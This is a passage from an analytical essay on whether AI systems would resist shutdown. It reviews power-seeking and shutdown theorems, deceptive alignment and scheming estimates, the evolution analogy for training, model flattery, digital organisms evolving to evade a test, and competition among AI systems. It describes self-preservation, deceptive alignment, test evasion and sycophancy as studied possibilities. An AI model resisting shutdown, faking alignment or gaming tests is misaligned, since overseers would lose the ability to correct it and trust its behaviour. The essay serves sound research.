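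*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) addresses this question with Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The agent moves among a finite number of states. At each step it chooses an action, which determines its next state or the probability of reaching each possible next state, and it receives a reward that depends on its current state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes reward.

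A small example shows how the proof works. An agent can end up in one of four places, the shutdown state or one of three rooms, and must stay wherever it ends up. Its only goal is to maximize its long-run average reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the four places. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so the best policy in the other 18 is to avoid shutdown.

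Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. They considered every way of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states, starting from any reward function, including one that favours shutdown. If the agent could settle in at least one state other than shutdown, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutdown. In this sense, optimal policies "tend" to avoid shutdown. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised the guaranteed share of versions that favour avoiding shutdown from a half to three-quarters for a small example environment with three alternatives to shutdown. In Pac-Man, an immediate death leads to one final state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach. They suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million would favour dying at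 once.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by the average reward an agent could expect if its goal were chosen at random. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the shutdown state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can settle in the better of two states gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. In this sense, shutdown reduces an agent's power, and avoiding shutdown is a way of seeking power.

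In the mathematics, shutdown is much like any other single place. The same theorem implies that a robot tends not to stay forever in one particular spot in the middle of a room. Shutdown differs because the robot can't leave it, so the robot has to avoid it altogether, whereas it can cross the spot in the room any number of times.

Several assumptions separate this result from a prediction about real machines. The agent follows an optimal policy in a finite world that it can observe completely, which no real system does. Every shuffled reward function counts equally, although, as Turner and colleagues point out, designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. They also say they don't yet know when agents that seek power in their sense would take it from others. Turner has since raised the more basic objection that a reward function doesn't specify a trained system's goal. Reward changes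 the system's internal workings during training, and the resulting system may not be aiming at reward at all.

### What Thornley proved

Thornley starts from features that a useful agent would probably have, rather than from a count of possible goals. His theorems show what those features imply about whether the agent will leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed.

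Suppose first that an agent loses nothing by interfering with the button. Thornley proves that it will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it would rather carry on, and try to get it pressed if it would rather stop. The proof requires six conditions, most of which are ordinary good sense. The agent thinks at least one step ahead. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It prefers a better chance of an outcome it prefers. Its ranking of two prospects doesn't change when a third becomes available, and it doesn't care how probability is divided between prospects it ranks equally. It also has no objection to interfering with the button as such. The coffee robot meets all six conditions when c is zero.

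This matters more if useful agents usually care how long they run, and Thornley gives a reason to think that they would. Imagine an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its run may be short or long, and it can find from zero to five facts in either. Among runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with four, it must prefer a long run with five facts to the short run, and the short run to a long run with three. It can therefore be indifferent between any given short run and at most one long run. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, the agent can be indifferent about at most six, so it has a preference in at least 30.

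The theorem doesn't determine the direction of these preferences. The agent in the example would sometimes rather stop early, and it might then try to get someone to press the button. The theorem also assumes that the agent can rank any two prospects, even if only as equally good.

Thornley then drops the assumption that the agent gives up nothing by interfering. A useful agent needs some patience, so it will sometimes accept less now to have more later. Suppose the agent would rather find 5 facts on Monday, 2 on Tuesday and 4 on Wednesday than 6, 2 and 1. Suppose it would also rather find 6, 2 and 1 than find 6 and 2 and then shut down on Wednesday. It must then prefer 5, 2 and 4 to the run that ends in shutdown. It will therefore give up a fact on Monday to avoid being off on Wednesday, if staying on lets it find those four facts. A more patient agent will give up more.

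To be sure that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone, developers must therefore make it violate at least one of the conditions. Thornley examined each condition and found that either violating it might not help or developers might be unable to train a useful agent to violate it. He doubts that the obvious approach, training the agent to dislike interfering with the button, can give much assurance, because interference can take many forms and developers can't yet tell whether the dislike is general or strong enough. He would rather explore agents that have no preference between runs of different lengths, an idea researchers have since tested in training.

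### From "useful" to "pursued"

Bostrom goes from claiming that survival would help an agent to claiming that the agent will pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the second claim needs much more support. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. The coffee robot has only one goal, so it has no other goal to weigh against disabling the switch. An agent with several goals might value its owner's wishes more than the coffee.

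Gallow makes a related point in *Instrumental Divergence* (2025). Being a billionaire would help him, but he doesn't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. He then asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if its desires were a random sample of all possible desires. He assumes that we expect no outcome to please it more than any other, and that learning how much it likes one outcome doesn't help us predict how much it likes the rest. Under these assumptions, an agent making a single decision between two acts, such as shutting down or carrying on, is equally likely to choose either.

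Gallow did find that the agent is more likely to choose acts whose results are more certain, acts that preserve its present desires, and acts that give it more choices later. The bias towards certainty needn't favour survival, because keeping a new and disruptive agent running may leave more to chance than shutting it down.

These findings are closer to Turner's than they first appear. In the example with three rooms, shutdown and any one room are equally likely to be the better place, as Gallow says. But carrying on lets the agent pick the best of the three rooms, so it is better than shutdown three-quarters of the time. This is Gallow's bias towards having more choices. He concludes that the biases are at best weak support for the idea that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. He also accepts that his way of spreading probability over desires is open to challenge, though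 he has asked his critics which other way they would use.

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions an earlier step, the claim that survival promotes most goals. He argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that the main existing accounts don't support the dangerous version of the thesis. The coffee problem avoids this difficulty because disabling the switch raises the chance of success from 90 to 100 percent. It is harder to say what would promote a goal such as honouring a friend's memory.

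One of Thorstad's objections is to counting reward functions. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move around inside Dreamland but can never leave. If there are nine dream states and three rooms outside it, shuffling the rewards puts the highest one in Dreamland three-quarters of the time. The theorem would then imply that most agents tend to enter Dreamland voluntarily. We could accept this, in which case the problem of shutdown has an easy solution. Or we could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between one dream state and another. But then the agent's behaviour depends on what it values, and counting states is a poor way to predict that.

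He adds that real agents don't get their values by shuffling. There are many ways to harm an old lady crossing the street and few ways to help her, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to rob her. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to bring training into the theory. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes their model as one in which an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have served it perfectly in training, so we can learn nothing from its training about situations it hasn't met. Thorstad objects that someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. Language models also learn general features of situations, and these carry over to new cases, though not perfectly.

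Some of Thorstad's evidence for this optimism is thin. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living person a tumour to speed up cancer research, and it refused. The refusal shows that the model could recognise an obvious harm when someone described it, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a long task. Thorstad is also arguing mainly against a larger claim, that AI systems will resist shutdown when continuing would lead to catastrophe for humanity. He thinks few people would deny that some systems resist shutdown in some situations.

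Thorstad argues, against Thornley, that an agent's preferences may change when someone asks it to stop. His dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it, but drops it when told to. A request can also give the agent evidence. Suppose the coffee robot loses 20 points for scalding someone and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it will. Carrying on is worth 1 − 0.2, or 0.8, and stopping is worth 0, so it carries on. If a bystander shouts at it to stop and it raises its estimate to 30 percent, carrying on is worth 1 − 6, or −5, and it does better to switch off. In Russell's similar alternative to fixed objectives, a machine is uncertain what people want and learns from what they do. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a game between a person and such an assistant, and looks for conditions under which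 blocking shutdown is never the assistant's best choice.

The same request has the opposite effect on a robot that cares only about coffee. From the shout, it infers that someone is probably about to switch it off. If the risk of shutdown rises from 10 to 90 percent, the most value it will give up to disable the switch rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Both robots calculate correctly and neither has any self-concern, but one stops when people ask it to and the other resists harder. They behave differently only because they value different things, and what a language model values depends on its training.

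## Whether training is more like design or like evolution

Developers of a language model write a measure of performance and an algorithm that adjusts the model to improve its score, rather than writing goals into it directly, as the programmers of Yudkowsky's imaginary traffic controller did. The fourth step of the argument, that makers can choose a mind's goals, therefore depends on how reliably training on the score produces the goal they intended.

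### How training changes a network

A neural network's parameters are adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Large language models have billions or trillions of them. Gradient descent, the standard training method, runs the network on a batch of examples, calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the error, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose raising one parameter by 0.01 would cut the error by 0.002, and raising another by 0.01 would increase it by 0.001. The algorithm raises the first parameter, lowers the second by half as much, and repeats the process with the next batch.

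Gradient descent changes a network in ways that improve its answers, regardless of why they improve them. Natural selection similarly spreads whatever traits lead to more descendants. *Genes did misalignment first* reports that Oly Sourbut has worked out conditions under which the two processes would produce the same results. In practice they differ a good deal, because gradient descent calculates which small changes would help, while selection can only act on the variants that turn up.

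*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose from its goal. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in a bottle, because someone designed it for that, but the cap isn't trying to do anything. The paper calls a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Many trained networks probably don't search this way, but a network that learned to plan would, and its objective could differ from the score its developers used to train it.

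### From contraception to inner alignment

Human beings are the usual example of such a difference. Selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but people want food, sex, status and children, and hardly anyone wants copies of their genes as such. This mattered little while sex regularly led to babies. Once people had reliable contraception, many used it to satisfy the same evolved desire for sex without having children.

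Hubinger and colleagues call evolution the base optimizer and the human brain a mesa-optimizer. In machine learning, gradient descent is the base optimizer, and a network that optimizes for an objective of its own is the mesa-optimizer. The inner alignment problem is to make the network's objective match the score used in training, and the outer alignment problem is to make that score match what the developers want.

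"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates inner alignment with an agent trained to navigate mazes and rewarded for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so an agent that seeks doors earns exactly the same reward as one that seeks red things. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first agent still goes to a door, while the second uses its maze skills, which are still intact, to reach the red objects, a goal nobody intended it to have.

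If an agent with its own objective understood that it was in training, it might perform well to keep the training from changing that objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. It would be self-preserving behaviour without self-concern, since the agent would be protecting its goal. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimated a chance of about 25 percent that a goal-directed model somewhat better than humans, trained by standard methods and aware of its situation, would perform well in training partly to gain power later for itself or other AIs.

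*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still uses the comparison with evolution, explaining inner alignment with contraception and the taste for sweet food. Hubinger and colleagues were more cautious about the comparison than many who repeat it. They say in a footnote that they do not expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny, and offer it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)".

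### Sweet food and flattering answers

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), another page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses why people crave sugar instead of nutrition. To want nutrition, a brain needs some idea of what nutrition is and which foods supply it, and our ancestors had to eat long before they knew this. A few genes could much more easily link a sweet taste to pleasure. Squirrels hoard nuts in the same unplanned way, and a handful of studies suggest they fail to recover 70 percent or more of what they hide.

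Yudkowsky and Soares think that training gives language models similar urges. Developers wanted the models to be helpful, but training often rewarded them for flattering the user. The models seem to have ended up with an impulse to flatter, which they followed even with users at risk of psychosis.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose raters judge 100 answers. In 90 cases the user is right, so agreeing is both helpful and pleasing, and the raters always approve. In the other ten the user is mistaken, so a model that aims to help will correct the user, while a model that aims to please will agree. If the raters approve of four of the ten corrections and seven of the ten false agreements, the helpful model scores 94 and the pleasing one scores 97, and training pushes the model towards pleasing people. If more careful raters approve of every correction and no false agreement,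 the scores are 100 and 90, and training pushes the model towards helping.

If none of the users in training is mistaken, both models score 100, so the score gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The developers find out which model they have when a user says something false.

The taste for sugar is most like this last case. When sweet food was mostly ripe fruit, wanting sweetness and wanting nutrition led to many of the same meals, and the difference showed up later. Flattery looks more like the case of the careless raters. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* (2026) attributes flattery to the training objective, since companies want people to enjoy using their models. If so, flattery is mainly a failure of outer alignment and weak evidence that models will acquire strange goals when the score is right.

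Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that AI developers are in the position of natural selection, not of an engineer who builds a machine from first principles. They expect a superintelligence made this way to want things that seem pointless to us, and to cause human extinction as a side effect of getting them. The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies* (2025), summarises their premise as the claim that we can infer little from a mind's training about what it will want outside the training conditions. Even if that is true, concluding that the AI's motives would be fatal requires further assumptions about its power and ambition.

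### Pope's objection

In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2022) argues that evolution never acted directly on anyone's values. It acted on genes, which build a brain that can learn, along with circuits that make some experiences rewarding. People then acquire their values by learning from those rewards over a lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts the network that does the thinking, so Pope thinks it is much more like a child's learning than like evolution.

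Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, calculates that a brain that changes itself twice a second would make about 1.2 billion changes in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the species' genes once. To recreate this arrangement, Pope says, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose own training signal made no reference to what people want, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and never intervene. He compares this to a company using landmines as hubcaps, whose exploding cars would teach other carmakers nothing.

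Perhaps not all of these conditions are necessary. A learner could acquire unwanted goals without a billionfold advantage over the process that made it, whether or not anyone had built it deliberately. But Pope has two more arguments that don't depend on the figures.

One difference is that evolution could not have made early humans want inclusive fitness. Selection can only spread a trait that varies, and no early human had the idea of inclusive fitness, so none could have wanted it more than the others did. Hubinger and colleagues made a similar point in a passage that Pope quotes, noting that nothing our ancestors saw or heard could have told them that DNA existed. A language model, by contrast, picks up ideas such as honesty and helpfulness from its training text, so further training can attach motives to them.

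Pope also regards ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs, not as the same people in new surroundings, because everyone learns from the rewards of their own time. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he points out that our ancestors never came across ice cream, so selection had no chance to work against a taste for it. Developers can look for their own equivalents of ice cream and train against them.

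In 2022 Pope gave human evolution about 4 percent of the weight and human learning about 60 percent in predicting how an AI's values will relate to its training. He later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning.

Human learning does not suggest that learners want their reward signal either. Pope imagines a button that would give someone the greatest possible reward but kill a beloved relative. Most people would refuse to press it, because they have learned to value the relative and not just the reward. Still, the values people learn are usually connected to what they found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a future without them. If models are like this, their motives will often differ from the score but be recognisably related to it.

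### How others have answered

Pope's argument about missing concepts explains why nobody evolved to want inclusive fitness, but not why selection left so many people willing to have few children or none. Early humans knew what a child was, and some of them surely wanted children more than others did, so selection had variation to act on. *The evolution argument sucks* (2026), which mostly agrees with Pope, accepts that evolution could have made us much more obsessed with babies. It suggests that people with a stronger drive to reproduce would have had less time for other useful things, such as maintaining a community. Alternatively, a desire for sex may have been enough, since babies usually followed, which would make sex the equivalent of the red door.

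The idea of separate training runs doesn't fit contraception very well. The adults who started taking the pill in the early 1960s had grown up without it, and they used the new invention to satisfy desires they already had.

In the comments on Pope's 2022 post, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that the human case is encouraging. She suggested that evolution's real target for human learning was a set of things that helped our ancestors reproduce, including cooperation, sex, sweet and fatty food and a fear of death. People learn to care about these quite reliably because they get frequent feedback about them. But inclusive fitness depends on events after a person's death, so it is very hard for people to learn to want it.

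Wei Dai, a computer engineer, drew a gloomier lesson from the same facts. Dai suggested that evolution may have produced desires for food and sex because a desire for inclusive fitness was too hard to produce. Evolution also had millions or billions of attempts, with little risk that one bad attempt would ruin everything. Dai asked how developers would get an AI to value doing what is right when philosophers still disagree about what is right. Belrose's point about frequent feedback is a good reason to expect success with simple, checkable behaviour, but it doesn't answer Dai's question.

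Another reader asked Pope about a snake with human intelligence, raised among people. Pope agreed that it would probably learn very different values, because it wouldn't have human reward circuitry. On his account, evolution strongly influences what people want, but it does so through the circuits that make food pleasant and injury painful. An AI's developers choose its rewards themselves, and they don't need to include anything like pain.

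Yudkowsky and Soares accept several of these differences and think they make the outlook worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), they point out that the human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, which at two bits each is 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. They argue that genes with so little room could more easily build people who really cared about their friends than people with complete instructions for faking it. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it could produce friendly talk without friendship. This is possible, but it relies on a particular theory of how friendship evolved, and they say that biologists are still exploring guesses about that.

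Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025) gives more weight to Pope's point about concepts. He thinks the human concept of honesty is more likely to become part of what motivates models because they learn it early, although a model could understand honesty perfectly and not care about it. He also complains that pessimists count each case of bizarre AI behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easy. Still, he suspects that the motives of current models would look quite alien if we understood them fully.

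Carlsmith had already examined the comparison in *Scheming AIs*, with a thought experiment. Suppose human technology stopped advancing and selection went on acting on people for a very long time. They might come to want copies of their genes for their own sake. They might instead want something close to that, such as as many children as possible, or they might have large families as a way of gaining power for some other cause. Carlsmith has no firm prediction, and he lists several things that confuse the comparison with AI:

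- Selection acts on genomes, which build brains, which then learn values.
- Human groups also accumulate culture, and ideas compete with one another to spread.
- Nothing in human evolution clearly corresponds to an AI's chance of escaping from its developers.

The comparison would be closer, he says, if selection had acted directly on whole brains that already had all the relevant concepts, and closer still if it had done so from the beginning. Nobody has observed evolution of this kind. The nearest thing available for study is a neural network in training.

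### Dogs, birth rates and direct evidence

Boudry and Friederich compare training to domestication, in which, unlike in natural selection, someone chooses which traits to favour. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* develops a similar idea. Dog breeders, like AI developers, decide which behaviour to reward and in what surroundings. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Gradient descent should work better than breeding because it doesn't depend on lucky mutations.

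Breeding also produces motives that the breeder didn't choose. A border collie whose ancestors herded sheep may try to herd the children at a birthday party. This does little harm because a dog can't do much. The same article imagines superintelligent dogs that love their owners but replace them with people who would play with the dogs more.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that evolution didn't fail, because human intelligence has been a huge success by evolution's own measure. There are certainly a great many copies of human genes, but their number doesn't show what produced them. The population grew into the billions without most people wanting to spread their genes, and birth rates in many countries have since fallen too low to keep the population steady.

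In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about this dispute, the character Simplicia objects that people train deep learning systems for very specific tasks all the time and get what they trained for. This fairly describes ordinary experience, but it mostly concerns performance. The agent that liked red things also reached the door every time in training, so its performance there did not show what it liked.

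*The evolution argument sucks* recommends giving up the analogy with evolution because researchers can now test trained systems directly. Similarly, when we know a lot about a particular war, we don't estimate its casualties from the average of all wars. The article accepts only the weak conclusion that a selection process can produce something with goals other than the selection criterion. *Against most AI risk analogies* also allows that human evolution can illustrate the logical possibility of inner misalignment, but not how likely it is.

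One reader of *The evolution argument sucks* replied that the main argument doesn't depend on evolution. Even when a system gets a good score, we don't know how it does so, and we can't say much about what it will do in new conditions until we study it further. The maze and the invented ratings both illustrate this. Pope's objections don't apply to this argument, but they do weaken the prediction that the motives will be wildly different from anything the developers intended.

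### Motives nobody chose

A trained model is a designed mind only in some respects. People choose its training data and how it is scored, and they can change both later. They don't directly choose its motives, so it may acquire some that nobody chose.

Survival could become one of these motives the way redness did in the maze. For that to happen through the score, staying in operation would have to depend on what the model did in training, and models that stayed in operation would have to score better. A model that answers one question at a time has no influence over whether it keeps running. By Pope's reasoning about traits that don't vary, its score could not directly favour a concern for survival. The score also could not remove such a concern if the model had picked it up elsewhere, such as from its training text. Studies that change the training data can test that possibility.

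Carlsmith thinks that models that have deceived people or resisted shutdown were mostly pursuing recognisable goals, such as being helpful or finishing a task. He says an intrinsic drive for power or survival might instead explain some cases. An urge to flatter is also unintended, but a model that wanted only to please its user would let the user switch it off.

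## Artificial evolution and selection among AI systems

Researchers in digital evolution build populations of programs whose survival depends on what they do. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes two common ways to select among the programs. Usually the researcher writes a fitness function, a formula that scores each program, and the computer copies the high scorers with small random changes. To breed a walking robot, for example, the formula might measure how far the robot gets before it falls. In the other method, programs aren't scored but compete for memory or processing time, and the next generation comes from those that reproduce.

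### Programs that copy themselves

The biologist Thomas Ray used the second method in a system called Tierra, described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray 1991). He started with an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and put it into a block of computer memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. Programs could read and run their neighbours' code but could not overwrite it. Random errors changed about one bit in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Once the memory was 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that made errors moved up the queue.

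About 375 copies filled the memory, and shorter programs soon appeared. In one case a mutation made a program treat a marker in its middle as its end, so its offspring had only 45 instructions and lacked the copying code. They could reproduce only near a full-length program, by running that program's copying code. Ray called them parasites. Some hosts evolved resistance, and then a parasite of 51 instructions evolved that could overcome it. "Hyper-parasites" appeared later, which captured the processing time of any parasite that ran their code and used it to copy themselves.

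The hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, which left a population of close relatives. Programs then evolved that could reproduce only beside similar programs, because each relied on a neighbour's code to send execution back to its own beginning. This cooperation let them shrink to 61 instructions. Cheaters of 27 instructions eventually moved between the cooperators and captured control of execution as it passed from one to the next.

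Selection in Tierra favoured fast copying more than long life. The shortest self-copying programs had 22 instructions and needed 146 steps to reproduce, compared with 839 for the original program. In the early stages of a run, most programs reproduced only once before the reaper deleted them. Survival mattered only as far as it helped reproduction, as with Pacific salmon.

### Playing dead

A clearer case of self-preserving behaviour arose by accident. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers how digital evolution had surprised them and published 32 of their stories. One came from the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who was studying how self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was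 faster than its parent.

Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs but copy quickly everywhere else. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds down each line of descent and deleting any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

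Mutation produced a few programs that happened to stop when they received the test's inputs, without any awareness of the test. The test then removed their faster rivals that did not stop. A test that decides which programs survive therefore favours any program that passes it, including those that behave differently afterwards.

### Robots that share food

According to Hamilton's rule, helping spreads when relatedness is greater than the cost of helping divided by its benefit. Biologists can seldom measure those costs and benefits in animals. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) therefore set them in advance for groups of small wheeled robots.

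Eight robots in an arena 50 centimetres square pushed food items towards a white wall. Each robot had a neural network with 33 connection strengths, which served as its genes. One of the network's outputs determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or split it equally among the other seven. If keeping an item is worth 1 point and sharing it gives the others 4 points in total, the ratio of cost to benefit is 0.25.

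The researchers controlled relatedness by putting clones in the groups. In a group of seven clones and one unrelated robot, 21 of the 28 possible pairs are clones, so relatedness averages 0.75. The researchers tested five levels of relatedness with five cost-to-benefit ratios, and for each of the 25 combinations they evolved 20 populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations. They used a detailed physics simulation because physical robots would have taken far too long.

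The first robots had random genes and shared about half of their food. Robots evolved to share nearly everything when relatedness exceeded the ratio of cost to benefit, and almost nothing when it was lower. When the two were equal, sharing still averaged about half but varied widely between populations. Hamilton's rule predicts this too, since selection then favours neither sharing nor keeping food.

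The robots could not tell clones from strangers or remember past encounters. Sharing spread because the groupmates who benefited were usually clones. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson have objected that inclusive fitness calculations work only when effects are small and additive. Hamilton's rule held in this experiment even though more than 40 percent of the mutations tested changed a robot's performance by over a quarter. The experiment did not test whether the rule holds when effects are not additive, because Waibel and colleagues designed the rewards to add up.

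*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) describes a similar result with pairs of robots. Robots paired with clones evolved to help often, while those paired with unrelated partners helped less than they would have by chance, which means they had evolved to avoid helping.

### Feeding offspring without a score

Waibel's robots reproduced according to a score, but the simulated agents in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) reproduced without one. The researchers put 2,000 agents with random neural networks on a 100-by-100 grid where plants grew. Each agent began with 65 units of energy and lost 0.1 at every time step, plus 1 for each action, so an agent that acted constantly and never ate would die after about 60 steps. Eating a plant added 20 units. An agent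 with at least 85 units could use 30 to produce one offspring, which received a copy of the parent's network with small random changes.

Agents could also give a plant's worth of energy to a neighbour. Feeding its offspring did not help an agent survive, but the researchers expected this behaviour to evolve if infants had enough trouble surviving alone. They therefore made infancy harder by giving infants less energy from each plant, making them fail more often when they tried to eat, or slowing their movement. They ran each version 20 times for 500,000 steps.

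Agents fed others more, and favoured their own offspring more, in worlds where a meal was associated with a larger increase in an infant's lifespan. Differences in this benefit accounted for about 25 percent of the variation in feeding and 12 percent of the variation in favouritism. The measure of benefit is imperfect because an infant that happens to live longer also has more chances to receive a meal.

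In two further experiments, Taylor-Davies and colleagues found that the pattern weakened when they removed the signal that identified agents' own infants, and weakened considerably more when they made newborns appear at random places instead of beside their parents. Parents could apparently favour their offspring to a large extent just by feeding whoever was nearby.

### Behaviour without concern

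These experiments show that selection can produce self-preserving and kin-favouring behaviour in things that have no cells, hormones or nerves. So not being alive doesn't prevent a machine from behaving this way. But the experiments don't show that selection is the only possible source of such behaviour, because evidence that selection can produce it doesn't rule out other causes.

The experiments also don't show self-concern or kin concern. Taylor-Davies's agents react to what is in front of them and have no memory, and a sharing robot has only 33 adjustable numbers. Neither has a representation of its own future that it could value. They are more like the slime mould cells that die to form a stalk than a mother who worries about her child. Selection might produce real concern in machines that can plan, but these experiments are too simple to show whether it would.

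These results settle even less about systems that people make by other methods. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024) notes that researchers in that field design the copying mechanism by hand. Gradient descent adjusts a language model without a population of models that copy themselves or die. The results apply to real AI only to the extent that something like selection acts on it.

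### Competition and domestication

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will subject AI systems to natural selection. Many AI systems exist, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones, so Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection hold. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals and to hand them more and more decisions. In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, he predicts that "those agents will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

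In nature, altruism usually depends on kinship or on returned favours, and Hendrycks doubts that either would protect people from AI systems much more capable than they are. The robot experiments give this some support, since clones evolved to share nearly everything with one another and an AI system would not be related to us.

Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions also hold for dog breeding. Breeders made many dogs gentle by killing or not breeding the ones that attacked people. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it matters little in biological theory. Boudry and Friederich think it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will evolve. They count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so they are only partly domesticated. Today's AI systems are fully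 domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and discard.

Selection by people doesn't make AI systems safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Boudry and Friederich claim only that such selection has no general tendency to produce selfishness. They add that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite fierce competition. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed Pan Am's security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But they acknowledge that engineers understand aircraft and reactors far better than neural networks, and that AI can go wrong in many more ways. Customers punish failures they can see, so competition protects less against a fault that stays hidden until a system is in wide use.

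An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfish motives. Boudry and Friederich object that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They are right about an AI that plans its deception, but Ofria's programs got past a test without any prior selfishness or understanding. Those programs copied themselves and Ofria controlled only the deletions, but something similar could happen when people do all the copying.

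Suppose a company has 100 versions of an agent, ten of which sometimes resist shutdown. Its tests catch eight of the ten, and it discards them. Only two of the remaining 92 now resist, but the same tests will keep missing those two. If resistance has no effect on an agent's other results, it will probably stay rare as the company copies its agents. If it happens to accompany a useful trait, such as persistence at long tasks, that gets an agent copied 10 percent more often, about half the agents will resist shutdown after 40 rounds of copying, even if nobody wants this outcome. The company can prevent it by improving its tests in the meantime, as Ofria did.

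### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment, as it did in Tierra. The distinction is much like the one between domesticated and feral animals. They argue that ecosystems reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple replicators. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that an organism can be dangerous without being clever. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates far more intelligent mammals.

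Boudry replied in May, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He agrees with the distinction but thinks AI is still firmly under breeders' control. One disputed case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the programming problems that determine which agents produce offspring. He is right about this, though agents that help rewrite their own code now do part of the breeder's work.

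Müller and colleagues also argue that domestication worked because farmers selected traits such as milk yield or the size of corn stalks, which don't help an organism escape. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, the trait that gives people control over other species. Boudry again points to chess programs, which have not become harder to control as they got stronger. But a stronger coding agent, unlike a stronger chess program, can also find flaws in the system that contains it, so its ability to escape could grow even if it developed no motive to escape.

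Control over copying is also widely spread, since anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters. Müller and colleagues warn that even if a firm selects for docility, later users may select for engagement, evasion of filters or skill at attacking computers. Boudry replies that thousands of separate owners bred dogs without any central plan, and that varied aims make it less likely that all the results will be selfish in the same way. This answers the worry about selfishness well, but it answers the worry about harm less well, as Boudry recognises when he compares such systems to addictive cigarettes.

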